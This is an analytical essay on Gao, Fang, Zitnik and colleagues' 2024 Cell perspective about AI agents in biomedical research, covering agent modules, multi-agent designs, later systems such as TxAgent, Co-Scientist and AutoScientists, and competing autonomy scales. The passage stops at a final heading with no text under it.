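# "Empowering biomedical discovery with AI agents": the 2024 Cell perspective by Gao, Fang, Zitnik and colleagues

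## What the paper proposes and how its agents are built

*Empowering biomedical discovery with AI agents* (2024), by Shanghua Gao, Ada Fang and seven co-authors, including senior author Marinka Zitnik of Harvard Medical School, proposes that biomedical research should use "AI scientists", systems that combine language models, other machine-learning models, laboratory equipment and people to form hypotheses, test them and learn from the results. The article is a perspective, a paper that sets out a view of where a field should go, and it reports no experiments. Its evidence consists of other groups' published systems, and many of its examples describe agents that nobody had built. The authors posted it on the preprint server arXiv on 3 April 2024, revised it on 24 July and published it in *Cell* on 31 October (volume 187, issue 22, pages 6125–6151).

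Anyone quoting the paper should know that its two preprints differ. In the April abstract, Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024) wrote that agents "are proficient in a variety of tasks", including self-assessment. In July they changed this to "are poised to be proficient". The later wording fits the rest of the article better, because they list agents' ignorance of their own knowledge gaps among the obstacles to using them. In the April introduction, they also look ahead to a future in which "a major biomedical discovery is made solely by AI". This is hard to reconcile with the abstract, where they present agents as an alternative to removing people from the discovery process.

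A large language model (LLM) is a model trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which can then converse, write code and call other software. An AI agent is a system, usually built around an LLM, that pursues a goal over several steps, using the result of each action to choose the next. A tool is anything the agent can call on, such as a search engine, a database of drug labels or a program that predicts whether a molecule is toxic. An experimental platform is laboratory equipment, often robotic, that accepts instructions from software, so the agent can run physical experiments.

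The authors explain what agents add to the software biologists already had. A database returns records that match a query, while an agent also has to decide which query to send and how to use the results. AlphaFold, the best-known machine-learning model in biology, performs one task, predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence with close to atomic accuracy. Earlier methods also include active learning, in which an algorithm picks the data points that would be most useful to label next, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Chemists have used reinforcement learning to search for drug molecules, for example with the GENTRL system.

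This last boundary is blurry because reinforcement learning researchers have long called their own programs agents, and developers use reinforcement learning to train the LLMs inside the newer kind of agent. The difference seems to be breadth, since GENTRL can propose molecules but cannot read a paper before doing so.

### The four modules

In April the authors wrote of LLM-based systems with modules added, and in July they described an agent as a "compound system" of modules. The change is mostly one of emphasis, since the LLM is central in both versions. Both also have the same four modules: perception, interaction, memory and reasoning. The authors illustrate memory with the design of an inhibitor, a small molecule that blocks a protein, but the other modules would clearly be useful for that task too.

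An agent first needs a way to perceive biological data, because an LLM works on text and a protein's structure is a set of coordinates in space. One solution is to translate everything into words, for instance by adding a written explanation to each instrument reading. The other is to place a small adaptor between the LLM and a separate model that already encodes protein structures, then train the adaptor on paired structures and text until the LLM can use the encoder's output. This training takes a lot of paired data, which the authors concede is often unavailable in biology because some cell types can't be accessed experimentally and rare diseases yield few samples.

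The interaction module lets the agent use tools and communicate with the chemist and other agents. To use a tool, the LLM writes a request in a fixed format. For example, it might name a program that estimates how well a molecule fits a protein and specify the molecule to try. Ordinary software then runs the program and returns the result. Developers can teach an LLM to do this by describing the tools in its instructions or by training it further on examples of tool use.

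The inhibitor example shows how an agent uses short-term memory, which is the information in the LLM's current input. The agent recalls earlier experiments on a homologous protein (one that shares an evolutionary origin with the target) and bases its first design on them. Long-term memory can be stored in the model's weights (the numbers set during training) or in an external database. An agent choosing a target might query such a database for genetic evidence that a protein matters in the disease. Adding a compound to a database is also easier than retraining a model, which can make it lose information it learned earlier.

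The agent then reasons from all this to form a plan. It may follow a single chain of steps or draw up several plans and choose among them. It may also revise the plan after feedback, such as an assay showing that the first molecule binds poorly or a biologist pointing out that the laboratory does not stock a reagent.

Few of these modules were new in 2024, and many of the systems the authors cite for them come from robotics, web browsing and general-purpose chat. The closest to a complete working agent was Coscientist, in which GPT-4 searched documentation, wrote code for laboratory devices and optimised a family of palladium-catalysed reactions. Those reactions are much simpler than the biology of a cell.

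### Why a language model alone is not supposed to be enough

Gao and colleagues justify building all these parts largely with a claim about novelty. In the April introduction, they argue roughly that a novel hypothesis is absent from a model's training data, and that training a model to predict the next word rewards text that follows the rules of grammar and meaning, whereas a new hypothesis requires creativity and grounding in scientific knowledge. They conclude that current foundation models (large models, including LLMs, trained on broad data and adapted to many uses) are not enough on their own for an AI scientist.

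The first premise, that new hypotheses are missing from the training data, does not by itself show that LLMs cannot produce them. LLMs routinely write sentences that are missing from their training data, and human scientists form hypotheses that are missing from everything they have read. The authors would need to show that recombining and extending known material cannot produce worthwhile hypotheses, and they do not. In July they added a remark that suggests the opposite, citing "emerging evidence" that generative models could produce novel hypotheses. One of their examples is a study that used latent knowledge in the materials-science literature to recommend new materials. The other is a set of LLMs that predict molecules after ordinary next-token training, the kind of training they blame for the limitation.

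The paper's point about grounding supports a compound system whether or not its point about novelty holds, and would have been the better one to lead with. A computer can check a suitably written mathematical proof line by line, but a person or a machine has to run an assay to find out whether a molecule blocks a protein inside a living cell. An LLM that produced brilliant hypotheses would need tools and a laboratory just as much as one that produced dull ones, and arguably more, because it would produce more ideas than people could test by hand. It remains unclear how much of the creativity has to come from the arrangement of the parts.

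### What the group built

Zitnik's group later built several agents along these lines. *TxAgent* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that answers questions about drugs and treatments. The keynote *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with "AI Scientists"*, given at a 2025 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR, presented it as a step towards the Cell paper's goal. TxAgent combines a fairly small LLM (8 billion parameters), 211 tools that query sources such as US drug labels, and a second model that picks out the relevant tools. Writing training examples by hand was not feasible, so the group had other agents generate 85,340 worked solutions containing 281,695 tool calls. On 3,168 questions about drugs, TxAgent answered 92.1% correctly, compared with 66.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. On 456 patient cases, in which a pregnancy or a second drug might rule out an otherwise suitable treatment,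 it led GPT-4o by 13.6 percentage points. Its accuracy was only 56.5% on questions that described the drug instead of naming it, still higher than GPT-4o's.

One objection to these numbers is that the questions come from drug labels, which TxAgent can look up, so the comparison resembles an open-book exam against a closed-book one. Gao, Noori and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *An AI agent for treatment reasoning over a biomedical tool universe*, which introduced a successor, ATHENA-R1. It has a different base model of the same size, 212 tools and an extra stage of reinforcement learning that rewards gathering evidence as well as answering correctly. ATHENA-R1 scored 94.7% on the drug questions and 82.9% on the patient cases, compared with 76.9% and 72.2% for GPT-5 without tools. Giving GPT-5 the same tools did not close the gap. It used them in 1% of the patient cases and did worse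 than it had without them, and requiring it to use them did not restore its performance.

However, the size of the lead depends on which model matches the answers to the options. Each model gives an open-ended answer, which is then matched to one of the listed options. GPT-5 did the matching for the scores above. When ATHENA-R1 matched its own answers, it scored 74.8% on the patient cases, 2.6 points ahead of GPT-5.

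Gao and colleagues also tested ATHENA-R1 on a task closer to discovery. They had it predict side effects for people with a particular pair of conditions who take a particular drug, then looked for those effects in the health records of 5.4 million patients. Of six predictions they discuss in detail, three showed a significant increase in risk and three did not. The largest increase was in acute kidney failure among people with hypertension and gout who take beta-blockers, with an adjusted odds ratio of 1.84. Such records cannot establish cause, and the authors offer the results only as support for generating hypotheses.

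The toolbox has since become a separate project, *ToolUniverse* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an open platform that held more than 2,700 tools by July 2026. Every tool has a plain-language description, specified inputs and outputs, and the same call format, so an LLM can use a database, a prediction model or a laboratory instrument in the same way. Other components find suitable tools, chain them together and write new ones, which a human expert must review before they are added to the library.

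To test the platform, the group gave two general-purpose coding agents 60 questions that require searching biomedical databases. With ToolUniverse, Anthropic's Claude Code went from 56.7% to 78.3% and OpenAI's Codex from 81.1% to 92.8%. On 70 questions about DNA and protein sequences, where both agents already scored above 90%, the gains were about five points. Codex was instructed to use tools in the runs with ToolUniverse but not in the runs without it, so the comparison is not perfectly clean. These agents had no special training on the tools and still gained a good deal from them, while GPT-5 had gained nothing. Perhaps the newer models are better at using tools, or perhaps database questions leave them less choice about whether to use them. If the newer models are better, the special training behind ATHENA-R1 may be needed only temporarily.

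Medea comes closest to the research assistant that the Cell paper describes. Sui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Medea*, built it for omics, the large-scale measurement of genes, proteins and other molecules in cells. One module plans an analysis, a second runs it with checks before and after, a third reads the literature, and a fourth reconciles the findings or declines to answer. The group tested it on 5,679 analyses of three kinds:

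| Task | Analyses | Largest reported gain in accuracy over LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best drug target among five genes, for a given disease and cell type | 2,400 | 45.9% |
| Judge whether disabling two genes together would harm a cancer cell much more than disabling either alone (synthetic lethality) | 2,385 | 21.7% |
| Predict whether a bladder-cancer patient will respond to immunotherapy | 894 | 23.9% |

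These are best cases. A fairer comparison sets Medea against the same LLM working alone, and there the gains are smaller: for drug targets in type 1 diabetes, 12.1% with GPT-4o and 8.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Absolute accuracy can also be poor. For one type of liver cell in hepatoblastoma, a childhood liver cancer, Medea raised accuracy from 7.0% to 13.6%, when picking one of the five genes at random would give 20%. (Medea can decline to answer, which may explain part of the shortfall.)

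Switching modules off gave a more telling result. GPT-4o alone almost always gave an answer, but it was wrong 49% to 80% of the time, depending on the disease. The literature module alone declined to answer in 77.6% of cases on average. The full system generally had the highest accuracy and declined least. This is decent evidence for the compound design, though the LLMs tested are now well behind the best.

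All of these tests used data that other researchers had already collected, and Sui and colleagues write that experimental follow-up remains essential. An outside review from 2026, *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, treats Medea's contribution as architectural and methodological. In July 2026 the group used Medea to scan 238,046 gene combinations for weaknesses that DNA-damaging treatments exploit, according to Zitnik Lab's *An AI agent for therapeutic reasoning across biological contexts* (2026). PROTON, a separate project on neurological disease, is a clearer case of testing an AI system's hypotheses experimentally. In December 2025, Zitnik Lab reported validating PROTON's predictions in molecular, organoid and clinical systems.

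## The roles given to agents and how they work together

A biology laboratory divides its work among people with different training, and Gao and colleagues propose dividing the work of an AI scientist in a similar way. In the figures of the Cell paper they name about a dozen roles, which are easiest to follow when grouped by the work they do:

| Work | Roles |
|---|---|
| Proposing ideas | A hypothesis agent forms hypotheses, estimates its own uncertainty and uses that to decide what to learn next. A brainstorming agent produces a wide range of research ideas. |
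| Finding information | A search engine agent gathers information quickly from search engines. A database agent retrieves records from databases. |
| Planning | A planner agent sets out future actions. An experimental planning agent improves a protocol before anyone runs it. A decision agent chooses what to do under given conditions. |
| Running experiments | A robotic agent operates laboratory robots. A computing agent runs computational models. |
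| Interpreting results | An analysis agent summarises findings and connects them. A reasoning agent reasons towards a plan and revises it after feedback. |
| Advising | An expert agent gives professional advice based on reliable sources, which can include human experts. |

The roles are loosely defined. The reasoning agent, for example, does what the reasoning module is supposed to do inside every agent. Gao and colleagues also use the word "agent" broadly. Their teams can include specialised machine-learning tools and human experts as well as LLMs, because much of biomedical research is not text-based.

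### How an LLM gets its role

Gao and colleagues describe three ways to give an LLM a role. Developers can fine-tune the model (train it further) on instructions and answers from many biological tasks, then use people's ratings of its answers to bring it closer to what scientists want. They can instead put the role in the prompt, with instructions and background from a biologist. Both methods take careful work by experts, and a role written by a person does not always steer the model as intended. The third way is to let the agent write its own role description and refine it as users respond.

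In a later system, the Virtual Lab, one agent writes the roles for other agents. According to Stanford University (2025), a human researcher gives a problem to a "principal investigator" agent, which works out what expertise the project needs. For a project on SARS-CoV-2, this agent created an immunology agent and a computational biology agent, among others.

The evidence that roles improve performance is weaker than Gao and colleagues suggest. They cite early results in which GPT-4, assigned the role of a clinician, did better on multiple-choice medical questions than specialised models such as BioGPT and Med-PaLM. But GPT-4 might have outperformed them without the role. A fairer test would compare GPT-4 with and without it.

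### From one LLM to a team

The simplest arrangement is a single LLM that plays one or more roles. The paper's main example is Coscientist, a chemistry system that Daniil Boiko and colleagues published in 2023. GPT-4 acted as its planner, turning a scientist's prompt into code that it sent to the laboratory device. This was an early demonstration that an LLM could run a chemical reaction from a written request. Google's Co-Scientist, a separate, later system, proposes hypotheses and does not control laboratory equipment.

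Gao and colleagues argue that a single agent tends to lack some of the skills a complex task needs, because LLMs learn to plan and reason by imitating examples without deeply understanding them. If each agent in a team takes a smaller subtask and has its own tools and knowledge, it can do its part "even with incomplete capabilities". Gao and colleagues describe five ways to arrange such a team.

In brainstorming, agents pool as many ideas as they can and hold back criticism. For Alzheimer's disease, an agent specialising in microglia (the brain's immune cells) might suggest studying how these cells prune the connections between neurons, while another specialising in neuronal degeneration might suggest examining proteins that protect neurons. In expert consultation, one agent or person asks another for a judgement. A doctor who diagnoses Alzheimer's from cognitive criteria could, in a borderline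 case, ask an agent whether brain pathology or other biomarkers point to the disease.

In a research debate, one team of agents gathers evidence for a position while a second team looks for weaknesses in it and better evidence against it. Each team tries to argue more effectively than the other, but the more persuasive team can be wrong.

Agents in a round-table discussion have no fixed sides. The paper's example is ReConcile, by Justin Chih-Yao Chen, Swarnadeep Saha and Mohit Bansal. Each agent answers a question, explains its answer and gives a confidence level. In the next round, every agent receives the grouped answers, explanations and confidence levels, along with examples of human explanations that corrected wrong answers, and can revise its answer. The agents then vote, with more weight given to the more confident ones. If two agents choose A with a weight of 0.3 each and a third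 chooses B with a weight of 0.9, B wins by 0.9 to 0.6, although most of the agents chose A. Weighting votes this way helps only if confident agents are more often right, and Gao and colleagues list overconfidence among the failings of LLMs.

The self-driving laboratory is the most ambitious of the five because it includes physical experiments. Scientists set its broad direction but do not oversee each step. In a search for a molecule that blocks a protein, hypothesis agents might first narrow down the possibilities and rank them by likely biomedical value and testing cost. Experimental agents would then design a test and direct other agents to run simulations and operate the equipment. Reasoning agents would compare the results with the original hypothesis, estimate how far to trust them, and use both successes and counterexamples to plan the next round. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing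 versions of such a system by what they achieve in a fixed time, such as the yield from screening a library of chemicals against a target.

### Three later designs

Google's Co-Scientist combines several of these arrangements. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues described it in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, published in *Nature* in May 2026, more than a year after the 2025 preprint. They do not cite the *Cell* paper, so the similarities are not evidence that it influenced Co-Scientist.

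A scientist gives Co-Scientist a research goal, and a Supervisor agent divides the computing time among the other agents. The Generation agent reads the literature and drafts hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between experts. The Reflection agent reviews them as a peer reviewer would. The Ranking agent then runs a tournament that compares hypotheses in pairs, with longer debates for those near the top. Each hypothesis starts with a rating of 1,200 on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A win raises the rating, and a win over a higher-rated opponent raises it more. An Evolution agent writes new hypotheses based on the leaders, and these also enter the tournament, so a bad revision does not automatically replace a good original. A Meta-review agent collects recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' prompts, which lets the system improve during a run without retraining.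 Google's *Gemini for Science* offers researchers an experimental tool built around this tournament.

*The Virtual Biotech* (Zhang, Eckmann and colleagues, 2026; later published in *Science*) uses a more conventional hierarchy, modelled on a human drug-research organisation. A "chief scientific officer" agent settles the scope of a question with the user, passes analyses to specialists in areas such as genetics and clinical data, and combines their findings. A reviewer agent checks the methods and claims and can prompt further analysis.

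In the largest demonstration of Stanford University's Virtual Biotech system, more than 37,000 agents recorded clinical trial outcomes as part of an analysis of 55,984 trials. The system then linked the cell-type specificity of a drug's target to the drug's progress through trials and its rate of side effects. The number of agents is little evidence of teamwork if most of them were processing separate trials. The system also proposed a strategy for targeting the protein B7-H3 in lung cancer and a possible reason why the drug vixarelimab had limited efficacy in ulcerative colitis. The paper *The Virtual Biotech* describes such results as hypotheses that need further testing.

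AutoScientists, a system of agents from Zitnik's group, has no central planner. *AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) cites the Cell paper as its first reference. The system usually has three analyst agents that propose experiments and six other agents that run them. All nine can read a shared record of the best model so far, every past experiment and the known dead ends. They discuss possible directions on a forum, criticise one another's proposals before using computing time on them, and sort themselves into teams. When a team stops making progress (after ten experiments without improvement, for instance), the agents reopen the discussion and may merge or split teams. The experiments are all computational, so the system is not yet the self-driving laboratory described in the Cell paper.

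### Co-Scientist's laboratory results

Co-Scientist is the only one of the three whose developers report testing its hypotheses in new laboratory experiments. For acute myeloid leukaemia, oncologists reviewed its 30 top-ranked drug candidates and chose five, of which three inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish. The most potent, binimetinib, had already been tested on its own in a trial with heavily treated patients, where it showed limited efficacy. Co-Scientist suggested using it earlier in treatment.

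Gottweis and colleagues then asked for candidates with no previous preclinical evidence in this leukaemia. Experts picked three, and one of them, KIRA6, had a clear effect. In one leukaemia cell line it reached half its maximum effect at 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 in a non-cancerous control line, an 18-fold gap that the authors emphasise. But the other three leukaemia lines needed 144, 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so KIRA6 was less potent against two of the four than against the control cells. These results make it a poor lead for the disease in general, though a reasonable one for one subtype.

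The liver results look cleaner, though they are also preliminary. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan and colleagues (2025) tested three types of drug that Co-Scientist had recommended for liver scarring. Two reduced scarring in organoids, small pieces of lab-grown liver tissue, without poisoning the cells. One of the effective drugs, vorinostat, is already approved in the US to treat one type of cancer.

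In the third test, Co-Scientist had to explain how certain pieces of mobile DNA that carry antibiotic-resistance genes spread across so many species of bacteria. Its top-ranked hypothesis, produced within two days, was that these pieces of DNA interact with the tails of many different phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Researchers had already found this in experiments but had not published it. The match is striking, but the people who set the question knew it had an answer, and much of a scientist's work is normally finding out whether a question has one.

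None of these experiments tests whether the team of agents does better than a single LLM. To test that, researchers would need to run a single LLM's suggestions through the same assays, with the same experts choosing among them.

### Whether teamwork makes up for weak agents

The argument for dividing work among agents relies heavily on a comparison with human teams. Kyle Swanson, who led the Virtual Lab study, says in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery* that drug-discovery projects went best when biologists, chemists and computer scientists all took part. But biologists and chemists know different things because they trained differently, while copies of one LLM share the same training, so a role mostly changes which part of their knowledge they use.

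This matters most when agents check each other. Suppose three agents each get 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong and take a majority vote. The majority is wrong about 10% of the time if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time, the same as a single agent, if they always make the same mistakes. ReConcile reduces this problem by combining different LLMs, but all of Co-Scientist's agents ran on Gemini 2.0 in the *Nature* study, and AutoScientists uses one model for all its agents. Errors can also compound as one agent builds on another's work.

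One of Co-Scientist's own tests suggests that the worry is justified. Gottweis and colleagues gave the Reflection agent ideas that were already in the literature and asked it to rate their novelty out of 10. Its average rating was 6.14 without web search and 2.38 with it, which is much closer to the truth. The Reflection agent, a second copy of the model told to act as a reviewer, was a poor check until it had access to outside information.

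Even with search, the reviews were only modestly good at telling right answers from wrong ones. On difficult science questions, search raised the chance that the agent would score a random correct answer above a random incorrect one from 64.3% to 65.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Other parts of the design helped more. For instance, the Evolution agent's revisions raised precision on the same kind of questions from 70.9% to 75.4%.

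Comparisons between whole systems are harder to interpret because the systems often differ in model and computing budget as well as in how their agents are arranged. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in its field. Co-Scientist's hypotheses eventually earned higher Elo ratings than those of the other models, but the ratings come from Co-Scientist's own tournament. Two of the other models, OpenAI's o3-mini-high and DeepSeek-R1, were competitive while using much less computation.

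Human experts also ranked Co-Scientist against three other models in a blind comparison on 11 research goals. Its average rank was 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. This was the best average of the four, but the lead is small, since four equally good systems would each average 2.5.

The AutoScientists comparison is better controlled because Gao, Fang and Zitnik gave AutoScientists, a team of agents, and Autoresearch, a single agent, the same LLM and the same computing budget for experiments. On 24 biomedical machine-learning tasks, the team ranked on average at the 74th percentile on leaderboards of human entries, and the single agent at the 66th. The standard errors are six to seven points, so that gap alone is not conclusive.

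In a task about training a small language model more efficiently, the team took 34 experiments to reach a result that took the single agent 65. When both started from a model that AutoScientists had already improved, the team made seven further improvements in 93 experiments and the single agent made none in 100. (One of the seven was a recalibration of the starting score to allow for noise.)

On a protein-binding task, the existing method's predictions had a correlation of 0.747 with the measured ranking. The single agent raised this to 0.809 and the team to 0.838, averaged over three runs each, so one agent achieved about two-thirds of the team's gain. The team also used more LLM tokens (units of text a model reads and writes), and the comparison did not control for this, so some of its advantage may come from extra computation rather than better organisation.

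They also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| Task (measure) | Full system | No analysts | No feedback between agents | Fixed teams | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a drug blocks the hERG heart channel (AUROC) | 0.867 | 0.738 | 0.819 | 0.807 | 0.853 |
| Cell-to-cell communication (odds ratio) | 0.924 | 0.858 | 0.908 | 0.628 | 0.435 |
| Drug binding to plasma proteins (correlation) | 0.873 | 0.813 | 0.714 | 0.811 | 0.784 |
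| Language-model training (loss, lower is better) | 0.9777 | 0.9817 | 0.9814 | 0.9833 | 0.9833 |

The full system did best on every task, and the authors conclude that its parts address different weaknesses. On the hERG task, however, agents working alone came close to the full system and beat every team that was missing one part. On plasma binding, removing only feedback hurt performance more than removing both feedback and the shared record. Perhaps a partly coordinated team can do worse than agents working alone, which would fit Gao, Fang and Zitnik's remark that multi-agent systems have sometimes done worse than their best member. The scores have no error bars, so the differences could also be due to variation between runs.

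I think that teamwork helps agents search widely and remember what failed, and that there is much less evidence that it corrects mistakes the agents share. AutoScientists gave consistent results when its developers replaced Claude with OpenAI's Codex, but they replaced it for every agent at once. A more direct test would give a team of different models and a team of copies of one model the same number of tokens and count how often each team agrees on a wrong answer.

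## The four levels of autonomy, tested on real systems

Dividing research among agents leaves open how much of it people still do themselves. Gao and colleagues grade this on a scale from Level 0, with no agent at all, to Level 3, where the agent works much as a scientist does. They look at three areas of discovery, and also at who does what:

| Level | Hypotheses | Experiments | Reasoning | Division of work |
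|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no agent | None | Machine-learning models run predefined tasks | None | Scientists set the hypothesis and the tasks, and do the work |
| 1: assistant | Simple and narrow, assembled directly from existing knowledge or data | Narrow protocols and a limited set of tools | Strong in one selected task; summarises findings | Scientists set the hypothesis and the tasks; the agent carries out the tasks |
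| 2: collaborator | Explicit continuations of trends in the data and literature | Rigorous protocols, a broad range of tools beyond the computer, statistical tests of the hypothesis | Weighs alternative explanations and the reliability of findings | Scientists propose a hypothesis and refine it with the agent; the agent sets the tasks and carries them out |
| 3: scientist | Creative and new, extrapolated indirectly from existing knowledge | New experimental methods | Refines its approach as results come in; links findings conceptually | Scientists and the agent form the hypothesis together; the agent sets the tasks and carries them out |

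An agent's overall level is the lowest of its levels for hypotheses, experiments and reasoning. The paper gives the example of an agent at Level 3 for experiments but Level 2 for hypotheses and reasoning, which makes it Level 2 overall.

This is a sensible guard against hype, because developers cannot call a program a scientist for doing one thing brilliantly. But an agent graded 3, 3 and 1 gets the same level as one graded 1, 1 and 1, so the final number leaves out large differences in ability.

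Gao and colleagues illustrate Level 0 with a study in which biologists used a version of AlphaFold to predict which proteins interact with DONSON, a poorly understood protein, and then formed their own hypothesis about its function. Their Level 1 examples include ChemCrow, which helps with organic chemistry tasks, and AutoBA, which automates the analysis of large molecular datasets. In 2024 they judged that several Level 1 agents existed but that Levels 2 and 3 had "yet to be realized".

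### Climbing the scale in genetics

A genome-wide association study compares the DNA of many people to find variants linked to a disease or trait. At Level 0, a geneticist picks such a study and runs a statistics package on it. A Level 1 agent writes and runs code that removes variants with too much missing data, corrects for differences in ancestry, estimates unmeasured variants, and tests for associations while limiting false positives. It also reports which variants it removed and why. The geneticist still chooses the question and the steps.

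A Level 2 agent receives a hypothesis and works out the steps itself. Gao and colleagues imagine a geneticist who suspects that a drug helps only some people with genetic generalised epilepsy. The agent would gather evidence from association studies, sequencing studies and a database of epilepsy genes, identify subtypes of the disease, and predict which patients should benefit. It would then run laboratory tests to check its prediction. A purely computational agent cannot run these tests, so the jump from Level 1 to Level 2 is larger than it first looks.

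At Level 3, the agent would start new studies and find cheaper, non-invasive ways to collect DNA. It would invent statistical methods to separate the variants that cause a trait from nearby variants that people tend to inherit with them, and develop laboratory techniques to test candidate genes in disease models.

Even this agent is less independent than the label "AI agent as a scientist" suggests, because it forms hypotheses together with people. Madrid-García, Benavent and Merino-Barbancho (2025) missed this in *From chat to act*, which applied the scale to rheumatology and described Level 3 agents as "capable of independently developing novel hypotheses". In their Level 2 example, an agent mines hospital data and proposes that disrupted sleep predicts flares of psoriatic arthritis. In their Level 3 example, an agent combines several kinds of molecular and imaging data from inflamed joints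 to form new hypotheses. The Level 3 agent uses more complicated data, but it is not obvious that its hypotheses would be more creative.

### Where the definitions are unclear

The original definitions cause part of the trouble. Gao and colleagues treat synthesizing concepts beyond a summary of findings as a Level 2 ability in their table and epilepsy example, but list it among the Level 3 abilities in the main text.

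Gao and colleagues' account of Level 3 hypotheses is less clear. In the table these are "indirect extrapolations from existing knowledge", but in the caption they "cannot be derived from existing knowledge". The descriptions are compatible if "derived" means logically deduced, since an extrapolation goes beyond what the evidence strictly implies. But then Level 2 hypotheses would also fit the caption's description, because continuing a trend is not deduction either. The difference between the levels would then be one of degree, and the paper gives no way to measure it. Two reviewers could easily disagree about which level a hypothesis belongs to, especially once it had turned out to be right and begun to look obvious.

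The paper also has smaller inconsistencies about who forms the hypotheses. At Level 1 the agent "formulates" simple hypotheses, yet in the same row the scientist defines the hypothesis. At Level 2 the scientist is supposed to propose the first hypothesis, but in an example about drug resistance the agent develops hypotheses autonomously.

### How other researchers have used the scale

Lu and colleagues used the scale in their pathology review and placed most systems at Level 1 or on the boundary between Levels 1 and 2. Of the 19 systems in their main table, they rated five as clearly Level 2 and none as Level 3. The five include Biomni, a general-purpose biomedical agent, and TxAgent, the treatment agent from Zitnik's group.

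To assign Level 2, they required that a system break down the task and choose its tools case by case. This is easier to check than creativity, since a description of the software should be enough. But the criterion leaves out hypotheses and laboratory work, so it differs from the weakest-area rule, under which TxAgent would struggle to reach Level 2 because it has no laboratory to work in. Biomni's rating also reflects how it organises its work. Lu and colleagues found that it can change its approach in response to intermediate findings, choose its own tools and retrieve outside knowledge.

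AutoBA's rating changed with the criterion. Gao and colleagues put AutoBA at Level 1 because scientists define its tasks in advance. Lu and colleagues put it at Level 1–2 because they found that it selects its own tools and can partly adapt its workflow. Half a level matters when so few levels are in use, so the five Level 2 ratings are weak evidence that anyone has built the collaborator that was missing in 2024.

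Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, borrowed from the scale more loosely. They combined it with three others, including the standard levels for self-driving cars, into a framework that covers cognitive capability (such as reading, planning, analysis and writing) and physical capability (work at the bench). From published reports, they estimated that future AI could speed up cognitive tasks by up to 100 times and physical tasks by up to 25 times. Eight senior biomedical researchers they consulted were sceptical that experiments would speed up that much.

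If reasoning and lab work advance at such different rates, an autonomy level set by the weakest area may mostly reflect progress in robotics. Rating the two separately avoids this problem. But Hebenstreit and colleagues still treat autonomy as emerging when both improve, a view not everyone accepts.

### Autonomy and capability

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user. Developers can therefore choose an agent's level of autonomy without changing its capabilities. The paper covers AI agents in general and bases its five levels on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

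To illustrate this, they imagine an agent whose model and tools stay the same at every level. Each time, the user asks it to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. As an operator, the user plans the work, and the agent suggests search queries and bits of code. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans and carries out the research but asks the user for advice. When the user is an observer, the agent produces the whole report alone, and the user can only watch or switch it off.

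Seen this way, the *Cell* paper's scale combines two measures. "Creative" and "rigorous" describe the quality of an agent's work, while who sets the tasks depends on how much people choose to delegate. A laboratory might require a brilliant agent to get permission before every experiment, or let a mediocre one run unattended all night. Neither arrangement fits well on the scale. This also matters for safety, because a system's ability doesn't determine how much supervision it gets.

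Autonomy is harder to separate from capability than Feng and colleagues suggest. To measure autonomy, they propose testing an agent with no help, then adding help until it passes some threshold of success. The least help it needs determines its level, but an agent that needs less help is also, other things equal, more capable. The test measures how much autonomy an agent could handle, which may differ from how much its developers have given it.

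King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, makes a similar separation for science. Ross King led the work on Adam, an early robot scientist, and proposes six levels that describe only how much people intervene:

| King's level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Performs the calculations and searches they request | Everything else |
| 1: task | Performs one bounded task | Define the task and interpret the result |
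| 2: workflow | Links several tasks, and may propose hypotheses or experiments | Select, approve and pass on information repeatedly |
| 3: closed loop | Chooses and runs experiments, then updates a model | Fix the question, the available actions and the limits |
| 4: research programme | Forms its own smaller questions and hypotheses, and tests them | Set broad goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
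| 5: open-ended | Finds important problems and creates new concepts and methods | Do not intervene in the discovery process |

King wants researchers to report capability, generality, scale, reliability, scientific significance and risk separately from a system's level. A Level 3 system might make an important discovery, while a Level 5 system might produce trivial or incorrect work. But the highest level still implies some capability, since a system could hardly find important problems and create new methods without being good at science.

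Gao and colleagues built scientific ability into their scale because, they argued, existing scales looked only at how people and AI share responsibility, ignored biomedical discovery, and focused on general AI that surpasses human performance. The complaint is fair, since a biologist choosing a system wants to know whether it can propose anything worth testing, and counting human interventions doesn't show that. This supports grading scientific ability, but they could have graded it separately from autonomy instead of combining the two in one number.

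### Adam, the robot scientist

Adam worked on yeast genetics years before anyone built LLM agents. According to King, Adam represented background knowledge and competing hypotheses in formal logic and chose experiments to help distinguish the hypotheses. It ran the experiments with laboratory robots, interpreted the data and revised the probability of each hypothesis. *Representation of research hypotheses* lists its equipment, including three incubators, three liquid handlers and three robotic arms, and gives its capacity as about 1,000 new experiments a day. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010) reported in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* that Adam had identified twelve genes responsible for catalysing specific reactions in yeast metabolism.

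Adam drew its hypotheses from a computer model of one small domain, so it would probably get Level 1 for hypotheses on the *Cell* paper's scale, and therefore Level 1 overall. But Level 1 describes an assistant that carries out tasks set by a scientist, and Adam chose its own experiments. In its division of work it arguably went beyond Level 3, where a person still helps to form each hypothesis. On King's scale, Adam fits Level 3, a closed loop inside a question that people had fixed. (It is no great surprise that King's scale suits King's robot.)

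### Robin, and who did its experiments

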